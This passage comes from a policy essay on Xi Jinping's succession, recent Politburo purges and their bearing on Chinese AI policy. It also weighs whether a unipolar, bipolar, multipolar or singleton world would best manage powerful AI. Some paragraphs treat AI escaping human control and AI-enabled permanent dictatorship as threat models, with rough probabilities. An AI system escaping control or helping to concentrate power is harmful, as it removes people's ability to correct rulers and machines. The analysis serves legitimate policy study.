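| Hu Yaobang | Deng | Lost his post in 1987 after student protests |
| Zhao Ziyang | Deng | Lost his post in 1989 and lived under house arrest until he died |
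| Jiang Zemin | Deng and other elders | Led the party until 2002 |
| Hu Jintao | Deng | Led the party from 2002 to 2012 |
| Xi Jinping | Senior party leaders, in 2007 | Has led the party since 2012 |

After Deng, the party developed habits that made handovers more predictable. The general secretary, its top official, served two five-year terms. Leaders aged 68 or older at a party congress retired and those aged 67 could stay, a rule that Chinese officials call "seven up, eight down". The heir joined the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's small top leadership group, a full term before taking over. He then became China's vice president and a vice chairman of the military commission, so that he knew the generals before he commanded them.

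These were mostly customs. The only formal term limit at the top of this system applied to the state presidency, a largely ceremonial post. The customs didn't always work smoothly. Jiang kept the chairmanship of the military commission for almost two years after Hu took over the party. Jost and Mattingly (2025) recall in *After Xi* that rumors of coup attempts and failed assassinations went around Beijing when Xi replaced Hu in 2012, though they add that the rumors may have been unfounded.

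Xi then dismantled the succession system that had brought him to power. In 2017 he promoted nobody to the Standing Committee who was young enough to be his heir. That summer, a corruption investigation ended the career of Sun Zhengcai, whom many observers had considered a candidate. The legislature abolished the presidential term limit in March 2018. In 2022 Xi took a third term as general secretary and kept General Zhang Youxia, who was 72, in the leadership. Czin (2025) notes in *Plotting the Course to Xi’s Fourth Term* that no civilian except Xi has served on the military commission since 2012, so nobody has been able to prepare for the top job in the old way.

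### The plenum and the fall of Chen Jining

The Central Committee, the body of about 200 full members that formally elects the party's leaders, began preparations for the 21st congress at a four-day meeting, or plenum, in late October 2026. It decided to hold the congress in the second half of 2027, according to People's Daily's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). No successor emerged from the plenum. Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026) reports that arrangements for electing delegates followed in early November.

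The party elected 205 full members in 2022, but only 162 attended the plenum, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post count of 35 full members who came under investigation or lost their seats in the legislature. The military commission has shrunk from seven members in 2022 to two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin.

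In the communique, the party said it had removed serious hidden dangers from its own ranks, the state and the armed forces. Less than four weeks later, on November 24, the authorities announced that they were investigating Chen Jining, Shanghai's party chief and a member of the Politburo. Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) lists only the standard charge of severe violations of discipline and laws. Chen is the fourth member of the 24-person Politburo to come under investigation since 2025, after Generals He Weidong and Zhang Youxia and the civilian Ma Xingrui, according to The Straits Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports* (2026). Once announced, such investigations usually end the careers of officials of this rank.

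Nobody outside the leadership seems to know why Chen fell. Bishop (2026) writes in *Another Politburo member goes down* that "we have no idea what got him in trouble." Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, speculate that his fall may be connected with the coming congress. They also note that he belonged to a network of officials from Tsinghua University whose most senior member had just retired, which may have left him without protection. Bishop also reports a rumor, from before Chen fell, that investigators would next turn to Yuan Jiajun, the party chief of Chongqing. No official statement has confirmed it.

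Chen's case matters more for the succession than the other three. In August 2025, Czin counted ten Politburo members who were young enough to stay on after 2027 under the age rule. Chen was among them, but He, Zhang and Ma were not, so nine remain. Chen was also party chief of Shanghai, a post that has led to higher office before, including for Xi. InfoMoney's *Nem os aliados escapam* (2026) calls Chen a possible successor, and Tan (2026), in *The political puzzle of Shanghai party chief Chen Jining's rise and fall*, says his career had seemed to offer clues to the kind of leadership Xi wanted. Shanghai is also one of China's main centers for AI, but no public information links Chen's fall to the city's role in AI.

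It is hard to tell whether the purges show that Xi is strong or that he is in trouble. In 2025 Czin argued that they showed strength, because Xi was discarding people from his outer circle and leaving his oldest associates alone. He suggested that the fall of someone in the inner circle, where he placed Zhang Youxia, would be a better sign of weakness. Zhang fell in 2026, but Xi appears to have removed him and stayed firmly in charge, so his fall is not clear evidence of weakness.

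### The successor's dilemma

Once a leader names an heir, ambitious officials start to court the heir, because the heir will control their careers for longer than an old leader can. The leader may suspect the heir of wanting the job early, and the heir may fear a purge and so have a reason to act first. Neither can make a promise the other can safely rely on. Fearon described the same commitment problem between rising and declining states.

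The position is dangerous for the heir as well. If an heir had a 15 percent chance of losing his position each year, his chance of keeping it for a five-year term would be 44 percent (0.85 to the fifth power), and for ten years about 20 percent. Heidi Østbø Haugen, a professor at the University of Oslo, compares being China's designated successor to having a target on the back of one's jacket (Solheim and Lote, 2026, *Hvem skal styre Kina etter Xi Jinping?*). A clever candidate might therefore hide his ambition, which would make it harder for Xi to tell who is able and loyal.

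If the leader names no successor, he keeps his authority for now but makes a struggle after his death more likely. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found in *Countering Coups* (2017) that dictatorships with succession rules had fewer coup attempts, probably because officials who expect a fair chance at power later have less reason to seize it now. China had started to develop such rules before Xi discarded them.

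The purges make both choices worse by reducing the number of candidates and leaving the rest distrustful of one another. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias, quoted by Infobae, write that Xi can replace the men he has removed but not the trust. AI wouldn't solve the succession problem. In the permanent dictatorship that Aschenbrenner fears, obedient robots and constant surveillance could protect a ruler from a coup, but somebody would still have to inherit control of them.

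### How much one leader can change

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examines how economic growth changed after leaders died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The economy shouldn't affect the timing of such deaths, so any unusual change in growth afterwards probably comes from the change of leader. Growth before and after an ordinary change of leader doesn't show much about the leader's effect, because leaders often fall when the economy is already in trouble.

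"Do Leaders Matter?" compares economic growth in the years just before and just after the deaths of 57 national leaders in office since the Second World War. Growth shifted by more than chance would explain. The paper estimates that replacing an average leader with one better than about five out of six others would raise annual growth by around 1.5 percentage points. Over ten years, that would make an economy 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. The effect was strongest in autocracies, and there was no clear effect in democracies. China is one of the most striking examples, with growth of around 2 percent a year under Mao and around 6 percent afterwards.

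This is good evidence that autocrats matter, but it doesn't show whether the next one will be better or worse. The study measured economic growth, so it is only indirect evidence about technology policy or relations with Washington.

In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), Joseph Torigian argues that Nikita Khrushchev and Deng won the power struggles after Stalin and Mao more through personal prestige, damaging information about rivals and control of soldiers and secret police than through policy or party institutions. The common view is that they offered colleagues more attractive policies and the party's institutions let them build a majority. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief, backed some surprisingly liberal measures in 1953, but his rivals still had him arrested and shot. Torigian also finds that Hua and Deng disagreed less about economic policy than the party later claimed.

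If Torigian is right, a candidate's views won't help us much in predicting whether he will win. But policy changed a great deal after both deaths, partly because several contenders already agreed that it had to. When contenders agree in this way, the old leader's departure may matter more than who succeeds him.

Communist rule in China would probably survive if Xi died in office. *When Dictators Die* (Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, 2016) found that the regime outlasted the leader in 92 percent of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014.

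### The next generation of officials

Officials born in the 1960s will probably take many senior posts at the 2027 congress. Xi's generation spent part of its youth in the Cultural Revolution, and Xi was sent to work in a poor village. The younger officials mostly went to university after the reforms began and built their careers while China was getting richer and trading with the West. Hindustan Times' *China’s Communist Party faces a generational shift* (2026) raises the possibility that they will think more freely than their elders.

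*Who Democratizes?* (2017), by Thomas Gift and Daniel Krcmaric, offers some evidence that autocracies are more likely to become democratic under leaders who studied in the West. But in China the party decides who rises, and it has decades to weed out people whose loyalty it doubts. Chen Jining spent about ten years in Britain and earned a doctorate at Imperial College London, yet Tatlow and Feng note that nobody had publicly questioned his loyalty to the party. People can also admire foreign science, or even foreign cities, without wanting foreign politics. Qian Xuesen studied at MIT and Caltech, then went home to lead China's missile program.

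For AI policy, a leader's technical training may matter more than time spent abroad. Yuan Jiajun, whom some analysts see as a possible successor, was a rocket scientist and ran part of China's space program. A leader with that background might understand AI better than Xi does. As a result, he could take its dangers more seriously, or have more confidence in a huge state project like the one that put Chinese astronauts in orbit.

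The generation that follows Xi may also be younger than most people expect. If he serves a fourth term to 2032, all nine of the remaining Politburo members born in the 1960s will be at least 68 by then, too old under the customary age limit. *In China, a Forbidden Question Looms* (Buckley, 2025) raises the possibility that the heir will come from officials born in the 1970s, as would have to happen unless Xi ignores the limit. Outsiders know very little about what these officials think of AI.

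### Why policy might hold steady anyway

China wanted technological independence long before Xi took power. A 2006 science plan, issued under Hu Jintao, called for "indigenous innovation" and less reliance on foreign technology. Any successor would inherit the current five-year plan, the state's investment funds, and thousands of local officials and companies that benefit from both. Czin expects Xi's policies to change little in a fourth term, because Xi probably believes his plan to make China a technological and industrial power is working.

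As long as Washington restricts chip sales, American policy also gives every Chinese leader a reason to pay for domestic chips, whatever he thinks of Xi. ORCA, a research organization in New Delhi, expects economic policy to be more open to change after Xi than foreign policy, mainly because of the rivalry with the United States. It suggests that a successor might prefer markets to state control but would probably be too weak to push through difficult reforms.

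The Soviet Union is the best example of a new leader changing course despite established party institutions and a rivalry with Washington. Its institutions were older than China's, and the rivalry was at least as intense. Three Soviet leaders died in 28 months between 1982 and 1985, and the first two replacements changed little in foreign policy. The third, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty in December 1987 that abolished a class of nuclear missiles and let each side inspect the other. Hardly anyone had predicted this when he took over. But the pressure to change course was greater than it is in China now, because the Soviet economy was in worse shape.

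A more moderate leader would not necessarily give up China's ambitions in AI. An essay in The Asan Forum, published by a South Korean institute, suggests that Beijing might return to something like Deng's approach, putting development at home first and keeping a low profile abroad. Deng kept a low profile partly so that China could gain strength. A successor who did the same might talk less about leading the world in AI while continuing to fund the same laboratories.

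### A fourth term with no heir

Most published forecasts expect Xi to stay, and the fact that he has no heir so close to the congress supports them. If he stays, AI spending will probably follow present plans. Czin thinks Xi has become more careful with money as he has aged, so an American-style surge in state spending on AI looks unlikely unless Xi comes to believe that an intelligence explosion is close.

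Private AI companies would keep the support they have now, but nobody could be sure how long it would last. The purges add to the uncertainty, because officials who fear investigation may find it safer to approve nothing. Tatlow and Feng describe an open letter in which Xue Jian, a Chinese businessman in Tokyo, accused Xi of persecuting entrepreneurs and urged him not to take a fourth term. Xue is an exile with strong views, but other founders may share his worries without saying so.

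Military AI might suffer more from the purges. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported that arms revenues at China's largest military companies fell by 10 percent in 2024 as corruption cases delayed or ended major contracts. New officers could eventually spend the military's money better. For a few years, though, the armed forces will have inexperienced commanders who are afraid of making mistakes, and Xi may hesitate to trust them with a war.

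Czin thinks Xi's policy is more likely to change on Taiwan than on any other issue. He considers 2028 more important than 2027 because Taiwan elects a president that January. If the Democratic Progressive Party, which rejects Beijing's claim to the island, wins for a fourth time in a row, Xi may conclude that his patience has achieved nothing. He will also be thinking about his legacy. Czin doubts that Xi would gamble on an invasion but can imagine him seizing Taiwan's small offshore islands or sending military aircraft over Taiwan itself.

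Xi has enough authority to make an agreement with Washington and order officials to carry it out. This would help with an AI deal, which would need cooperation from the army, the ministries and private companies. But his control isn't complete. Infobae reports that in a speech published in October, Xi complained that officials ignored some directives or carried them out wrongly. Czin also finds that China has tended to be more assertive abroad when it felt strong, so rapid progress in AI could make Xi less willing to compromise.

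### A fourth term with an heir

The clearest sign of an heir would be the appointment of a younger civilian to both the Standing Committee and the military commission. Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice premier, is the only current Standing Committee member young enough to stay under the age rule. Infobae quotes the China scholar Xulio Ríos as saying there are no conclusive signs that Xi has chosen Ding.

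At Davos in January 2025, Ding compared AI to a car that nobody should accelerate without reliable brakes, and he warned against disorderly competition between countries. He was speaking for his government, so his remarks may be weak evidence of his own opinions. But an heir responsible for technology would want successes to his name, which could protect AI budgets even if growth slowed.

Companies might gain a little from knowing who would succeed Xi, at least if the heir kept his position. They would also be tempted to seek the heir's protection, which Xi could see as disloyalty. This problem would be worse in the army. An heir needs to know the generals, but Xi has just purged most of his high command and may not let anyone else build a following there. Decisions about autonomous weapons or AI in military command would probably remain with Xi.

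An heir would find it hard to be soft on Taiwan or the United States while rivals competed to replace him. He might support an agreement Xi had already made, which would make it more likely to last, but he would be foolish to propose one himself.

### A planned handover

Xi could retire at the 2027 party congress, step down partway through the next term or hand over in 2032. Retirement in 2027 looks very unlikely because he has prepared no successor. In their 2021 report *After Xi*, McGregor and Jude Blanchette considered several scenarios, including an orderly handover in 2027 or 2032, a leadership challenge and Xi's sudden death. They were already worried that his removal of term limits had made a succession crisis more likely, and five more years without an heir have strengthened that concern.

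Even a planned handover might be incomplete. Xi could give up the party post and stay on as head of the military commission, as Jiang did. The new leader could then adjust taxes, company regulation and the balance between state and private AI investment, and a weak economy would give him reason to do so. Private firms would probably benefit more in this case than in any other. But Xi would still control military AI and Taiwan policy, or at least have a veto over them.

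Foreign governments would find this confusing. Washington might reach an agreement with the new leader and then learn that Xi opposed it. But a leader about to retire sometimes wants to finish something large. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, less than a year before Jiang gave up the party leadership. Xi might want an AI agreement as part of his legacy, if he thought it recognized China as America's equal.

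Once Xi had fully given up power, the risk of conflict over Taiwan could rise for a while. ORCA thinks an invasion or blockade would be unlikely, but that a new leader might want a show of force to prove he controls the armed forces. Deng's invasion of Vietnam in early 1979, soon after he had gained the upper hand over Hua, is a worrying precedent, though he also had strategic reasons for it.

### Sudden death or incapacity

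American life tables give a 74-year-old man roughly a one in six chance of dying within five years. Xi has excellent doctors, so his risk may be nearer one in ten, but Czin points out that he is overweight and has a very stressful job. The risk of a serious stroke or gradual mental decline adds to the chance that he couldn't finish a fourth term.

China's formal rules only partly settle who would replace Xi. The vice president would become president, but that office has little power of its own. Under the party's constitution, the Central Committee elects the general secretary from the Standing Committee, but the document doesn't specify who takes charge until the Central Committee meets. Command of the armed forces would be the most urgent problem, since only Xi and one general remain on the military commission. Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* acknowledges that we don't know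 how the party would choose a successor if Xi hadn't named one.

Xi's incapacity could be worse than his death, because when a leader dies, everyone knows the post is empty. If Xi were alive but confused, the people around him could issue orders in his name, and anyone who suggested replacing him would be taking an enormous risk.

During a power struggle, existing AI programs would keep running for some months, because they are already funded and most of the researchers work for companies. New projects would probably stall while officials waited to see who won. Police and security agencies already use AI to watch the population, and control of those systems would be valuable to any contender. In the longer run, private companies could do well if the winner needed economic growth, or badly if the winner needed money to reward supporters.

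A deliberate attack on Taiwan would make little sense while rival Chinese leaders were unsure of the army's support. An accident would be more dangerous than usual, because it might not be clear who in Beijing could make decisions. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would help only if mid-level officials could use it without asking the top leader first.

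No contender for the leadership could safely make concessions to Washington in the first weeks of a succession, but an opening might come quickly after that. The Korean War continued through two years of talks, but the armistice came less than five months after Stalin died in March 1953. Historians still argue about how much his death contributed, since both sides were exhausted and Washington had hinted at using nuclear weapons. Still, Stalin's successors wanted calm abroad while they dealt with one another at home, and China's next leaders might want the same.

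### Whether Washington should wait

The value of waiting for a new leader depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, when Xi will almost certainly still be in charge if he is healthy, so people who share that forecast have to plan for Xi. If the technology takes until the late 2030s, an unknown successor will probably make the most important decisions.

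By a rough estimate, Washington is unlikely to get a better negotiating partner before 2032. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that Xi leaves by then, a 40 percent chance that his successor is clearly more willing to make a deal, and a 20 percent chance that the successor is clearly less willing. Waiting would then have a 10 percent chance (0.25 × 0.4) of bringing a better partner and a 5 percent chance of bringing a worse one. These probabilities are guesses, but even doubling the chance that Xi leaves would raise the results only to 20 and 10 percent. If AI is dangerous enough to need an agreement, such a small chance of a better partner is a poor reason to put off talks for five years.

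The same uncertainty is a better argument against steps that nobody can undo. Washington can relax export controls if a future leader offers something in return, but it can't take back a war or an attack on a data center. The motive to attack before China grows stronger also looks weaker because governments change, and an American president who expects a stronger China in 2035 doesn't know what its leaders will want. Xi, by contrast, has a reason to act sooner on Taiwan, because he is running out of time even if China can wait.

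The United States can't do much to influence who leads China next, and trying could backfire. A Chinese official seen as close to Washington would be in danger, especially during a purge. Contacts between institutions would be safer than contacts between individuals. For example, AI safety researchers from the two countries could meet regularly, as could their military officers. Such contacts might survive a change of leader in Beijing, as well as the change in Washington when a new president takes office in January 2029.

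## Which distribution of power would be safer

Nobody knows who will lead China or the United States when AI becomes powerful enough to upset the balance between them, so this section asks which distribution of power would be safest under both good and bad leaders. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that the world could reach any of these distributions. The best one for preventing war may not be the best for controlling AI or protecting freedom.

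### Peace under one leading power

The standard argument for a single leading power comes from Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). Great powers have often fought over which of them should lead, but they can't when only one is strong enough to compete. The leader can also discourage quarrels among other states, because everyone knows that the side it joins will win. This works only if the leader stays involved abroad, and Wohlforth considered American withdrawal the main threat to peace.

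Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), agreed that a world with one great power has no great-power wars, but argued that it encourages wars between the leader and weaker states. During the Cold War, a small state that quarreled with one superpower could often get protection from the other. With only one great power, it has no such protector. It may try to arm itself because it is unsure what the leader wants, and the leader may attack to stop it. If the leader withdraws instead, the stronger of the remaining states may fight one another.

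Monteiro supported this by counting "great-power years", so a year with six great powers counts six times. The last column below divides the length of each period by the number of wars he counted in it.

| Period | Great-power years spent at war | Wars involving a great power | Average time between wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many great powers, 1816–1945 | 18% | 33 | 3.9 years |
| Two great powers, 1946–1989 | 16% | 3 | 14.7 years |
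| One great power, 1990–2011 | 59% | 4 | 5.5 years |

The period with one great power was by far the worst by Monteiro's measure, but the figure for that period describes only one country, the United States. The period with many great powers had the shortest time between wars, and the period with two had the longest.

Wohlforth (2012) replied that Monteiro's measure was "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He wrote that the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful since the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths or an individual's risk of dying in a war. Both scholars could be right, since the leading power can fight frequent wars while most of the world is at peace. But two decades are too short to prove much, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came ten years after this exchange.

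Wohlforth also hoped that the toll of the Iraq war would make Washington more cautious, as Korea and Vietnam had. AI could weaken that caution. If drones and robots did most of the fighting, a leading power would lose few soldiers and its voters would have less reason to object, so the wars Monteiro describes might become more common.

A decisive strategic advantage would change much more. Monteiro's theory covers a leader that is stronger than everyone else but can't control them, and he says it would no longer apply if the leader gained that control. Rendall and colleagues describe that shift as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. The record since 1990 reflects American primacy, so it provides little evidence about complete domination. Domination might end war between states, but it would leave nobody able to resist the ruler.

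### Two powers or many

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), thought two great powers were safer than several. When there are several, each depends on allies about as strong as itself. In 1914 Germany's security depended on Austria-Hungary, so Austria-Hungary could pull Germany into a war. But in 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States was strong enough to oppose its allies without endangering itself. Two great powers also know who threatens them, whereas an aggressor facing several may gamble that they won't unite.

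Waltz thought two powers tend to overreact to each other, while several tend to miscalculate. He considered miscalculation worse, because overreaction leads at worst to unnecessary weapons and perhaps limited wars. But the limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, so his argument is mainly about peace between the great powers.

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of great powers grew. One of their reasons was that two rivals can concentrate entirely on each other, while each of five powers has on average only a quarter of its attention for any one rival, so a quarrel is less likely to escalate. Waltz thought that divided attention made governments miss dangers. Deutsch and Singer also thought that even systems with many powers eventually destroy themselves, and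 hoped mainly that such a system would allow time to find something better, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Deutsch and Singer* (2008).

History offers few cases for comparison, because most known systems have had three or more great powers, according to Ashford and Cooper's review for the Stimson Center. One exception they name is the eighteenth-century rivalry between Britain and France, which fought repeatedly. After 1815, Europe had several great powers and avoided a general war for almost a century. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly during the Cold War, but they also had nuclear weapons, which Waltz himself considered a major reason for the peace. Ashford and Cooper quote the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who sees very little reason to believe that the number of great powers affects the chance of war.

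AI could make overreaction much more dangerous than Waltz assumed. A superpower that overreacted in the Cold War bought too many missiles. One that overreacts now might deploy an AI system before anyone knows how to control it, or let machines decide when to fire. Waltz also relied on both sides having nuclear forces that could survive an attack. He thought even a possibility of retaliation would deter an attacker, because a country can't sensibly attack a nuclear power unless it is certain of success. If AI made a disarming attack look certain to work, two powers that watched each other constantly might be more likely to panic.

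AI might also let governments follow more rivals at once. A government whose AI systems watched every rival closely would be less likely to miss a threat, which would answer Waltz's objection to a world with many powers. But it would also give every quarrel more attention, which would remove one of the benefits Deutsch and Singer expected from such a world. Nobody has evidence about either effect, and Deutsch and Singer left radical changes in weapons out of their argument.

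### Who could control the technology

Waltz and his critics were writing about wars between states. The number of powers would matter for another reason if an AI system could escape human control. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, discusses a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Such a "singleton" could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world government or a set of effectively enforced global rules. Bostrom says singletons can be good, bad or neutral. They appeal because they could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve.

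Dangerous AI could be one of those problems. A singleton could slow down without fear of being overtaken, and could stop others from building unsafe systems. It might also keep weapons from spreading. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worries that North Korea could use superintelligence to develop biological weapons that its own scientists couldn't make.

If each power building superintelligence has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one loses control rises from 5 percent with one power to about 23 percent with five (1 − 0.95⁵). An agreement also becomes harder to check, because the number of rival pairs grows from one with two powers to ten with five.

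This calculation assumes that a power without rivals would be as careful as one with them. It would have less reason to hurry, but no other country could stop it if it made a mistake. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the leaders of any American government project keep the option to abandon rapid development if they learn that they can't do it safely. A monopoly would make that decision easier, but the leaders would be judging their own work, with no competing project to show that they were wrong.

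The tools for enforcing safety rules could also be dangerous. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that remote "kill switches" on chips could create security holes, that records of who has computing power would attract thieves, and that companies might influence the regulator to serve their own interests. If one authority ran such a system for the whole world, any of these failures could affect every country at once.

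Several powers could catch each other's mistakes, but they could also undercut each other's safety rules, as in the race game. A US-Chinese agreement that both countries could verify and enforce might offer much of the safety of a singleton without putting either in charge, but the 2026 talks have produced nothing close to one.

### Freedom under a Chinese or an American winner

Measures that protect people from terrorists or runaway AI could also reduce their freedom. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might reduce the risk of terrorism, but could lead to totalitarian rule and fix today's values in place, ending moral progress.

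If China won, its government would start without competitive elections, independent courts or a free press. The 1.4 billion people in China might lose any chance of changing their government, even if Beijing left other countries alone. If Beijing interfered abroad, people in other countries could lose that chance too.

Supporters of an American project often point to the separation of powers in the US Constitution. Katzke and Futerman doubt this would be enough, because the president, or a company running the system, might become too strong for Congress and the courts to restrain.

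*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power doesn't by itself prove that people will lose control permanently. Anyone who predicts this has to explain why the usual ways of correcting a government would fail. One possible explanation is that they depend on people who can refuse orders, as Aschenbrenner says of dictatorships.

Refusing an order achieved more in the United States in 1973 than in China in 1989, because Congress, judges and newspapers in the United States could act on the refusal. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire the prosecutor investigating him over Watergate. The department's two most senior officials refused. The third carried out the order, but the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders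 obeyed, and a military court sent Xu to prison.

If AI replaced soldiers and officials, some of these constraints would be weaker than others. No country has tried this, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on how each constraint works today.

| Constraint | What it depends on now | If AI did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers refusing orders | Conscience, and doubt about who will win | Gone, unless designers build refusal in |
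| Elections | Officials who count votes and security forces that accept the result | Weak if the losing side controls the AI |
| Courts | Officials and police who obey rulings | Could survive if the AI follows court orders |
| Control of public money | Agencies that need to pay staff | Weaker, because AI needs fewer staff |
| Power divided among states and companies | Separate money, staff and computers | Could survive if each keeps capable AI of its own |

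The winner's institutions would matter most before AI replaced its human soldiers. Congress could require that several independent bodies approve any major use of the winning AI system, and that military AI refuse illegal orders. China's leaders could write similar rules, but no independent court could enforce them against the party. An American winner looks safer for freedom, but that advantage might not last if Congress waited to pass such rules until the president no longer needed human soldiers.

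A rival power would not necessarily protect freedom. Suppose AI gave the United States a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship and China a 90 percent chance of remaining one. If the United States dominated alone, the risk of dictatorship everywhere would be 10 percent. If the two countries shared power, the risk would be 9 percent (0.1 × 0.9), which is hardly better. If two democracies had separate AI and a 10 percent risk each, it would be 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and the risks wouldn't be fully independent, because both governments would face the same temptation to misuse the technology. Even so, freedom would probably be safer if America's democratic allies had powerful AI of their own instead of just renting it from American companies.

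An American lead wouldn't automatically spread American freedoms. Drexel points out that American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, yet China turned it into a system of surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies.

### How other countries would respond

The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so nearly everyone living under American dominance would have no vote in American elections. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that other states distrust unbalanced power even when the leader means well, because it may behave differently later. Coalitions formed against Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany for this reason. Waltz expected states to balance against the United States too, by arming themselves or forming alliances, but said his theory couldn't predict when. China has since built up its forces.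 America's main allies have complained about American power but haven't joined a coalition against it.

Allies may accept a distant leader more easily than a nearby one. Waltz quotes a European diplomat who said that Europeans could agree on American leadership but not on "one of our own". Japan and the Philippines have a similar reason to prefer American power to Chinese power. Distance would be less reassuring if the leader could use AI to disable any country's networks remotely. States that expected the lead to become permanent would also have to decide early whether to balance against the leader, because balancing would be useless once the lead was permanent.

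Beijing's objection to American dominance is serious, whatever its motives for favoring a multipolar world. Chinese citizens would have no say in how Washington used its power, and Washington already limits which chips their companies can buy. Waltz made a similar complaint about his own country, citing its many interventions in Central America. The same reasoning counts against Chinese dominance in Asia.

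Many governments outside the two camps want more than one or two centers of power. Ashford and Cooper report that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has tried to speed up the shift to a multipolar world, and that Brazil's finance minister called his country "too big to be choosing partners". President Emmanuel Macron of France, an American ally, has said that Europe should seek to be a "third pole". With several suppliers of AI, such countries could bargain for better terms and replace a supplier that cut them off. They also have little reason to want another Cold War, since the deadliest wars of the last one took place in Asia and Africa. Smaller countries could still suffer in a multipolar world if each large power dominated its own neighbors.

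A dominant United States could try to make its position acceptable by sharing its gains. Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that a leading power can keep its position in a nuclear world only if it stays involved abroad and accommodates other states. In AI, accommodation might mean letting China grow rich from the technology, which is hard to combine with strict export controls.

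President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology, is a partial precedent. Drexel says the speech laid the foundation for the International Atomic Energy Agency and improved America's reputation. But the countries that received reactors gained no say over American nuclear weapons.

Other countries would welcome benefits such as new medicines or cheap access to AI, but Washington could withdraw them. A share of power would be more reassuring. Allies could, for example, keep copies of the most advanced models in their own data centers or hold a veto over military uses. However, extra copies would give thieves more targets, and vetoes would make it harder to act quickly. China would probably want its own veto before trusting the arrangement, and if the United States agreed, it would no longer be fully dominant.
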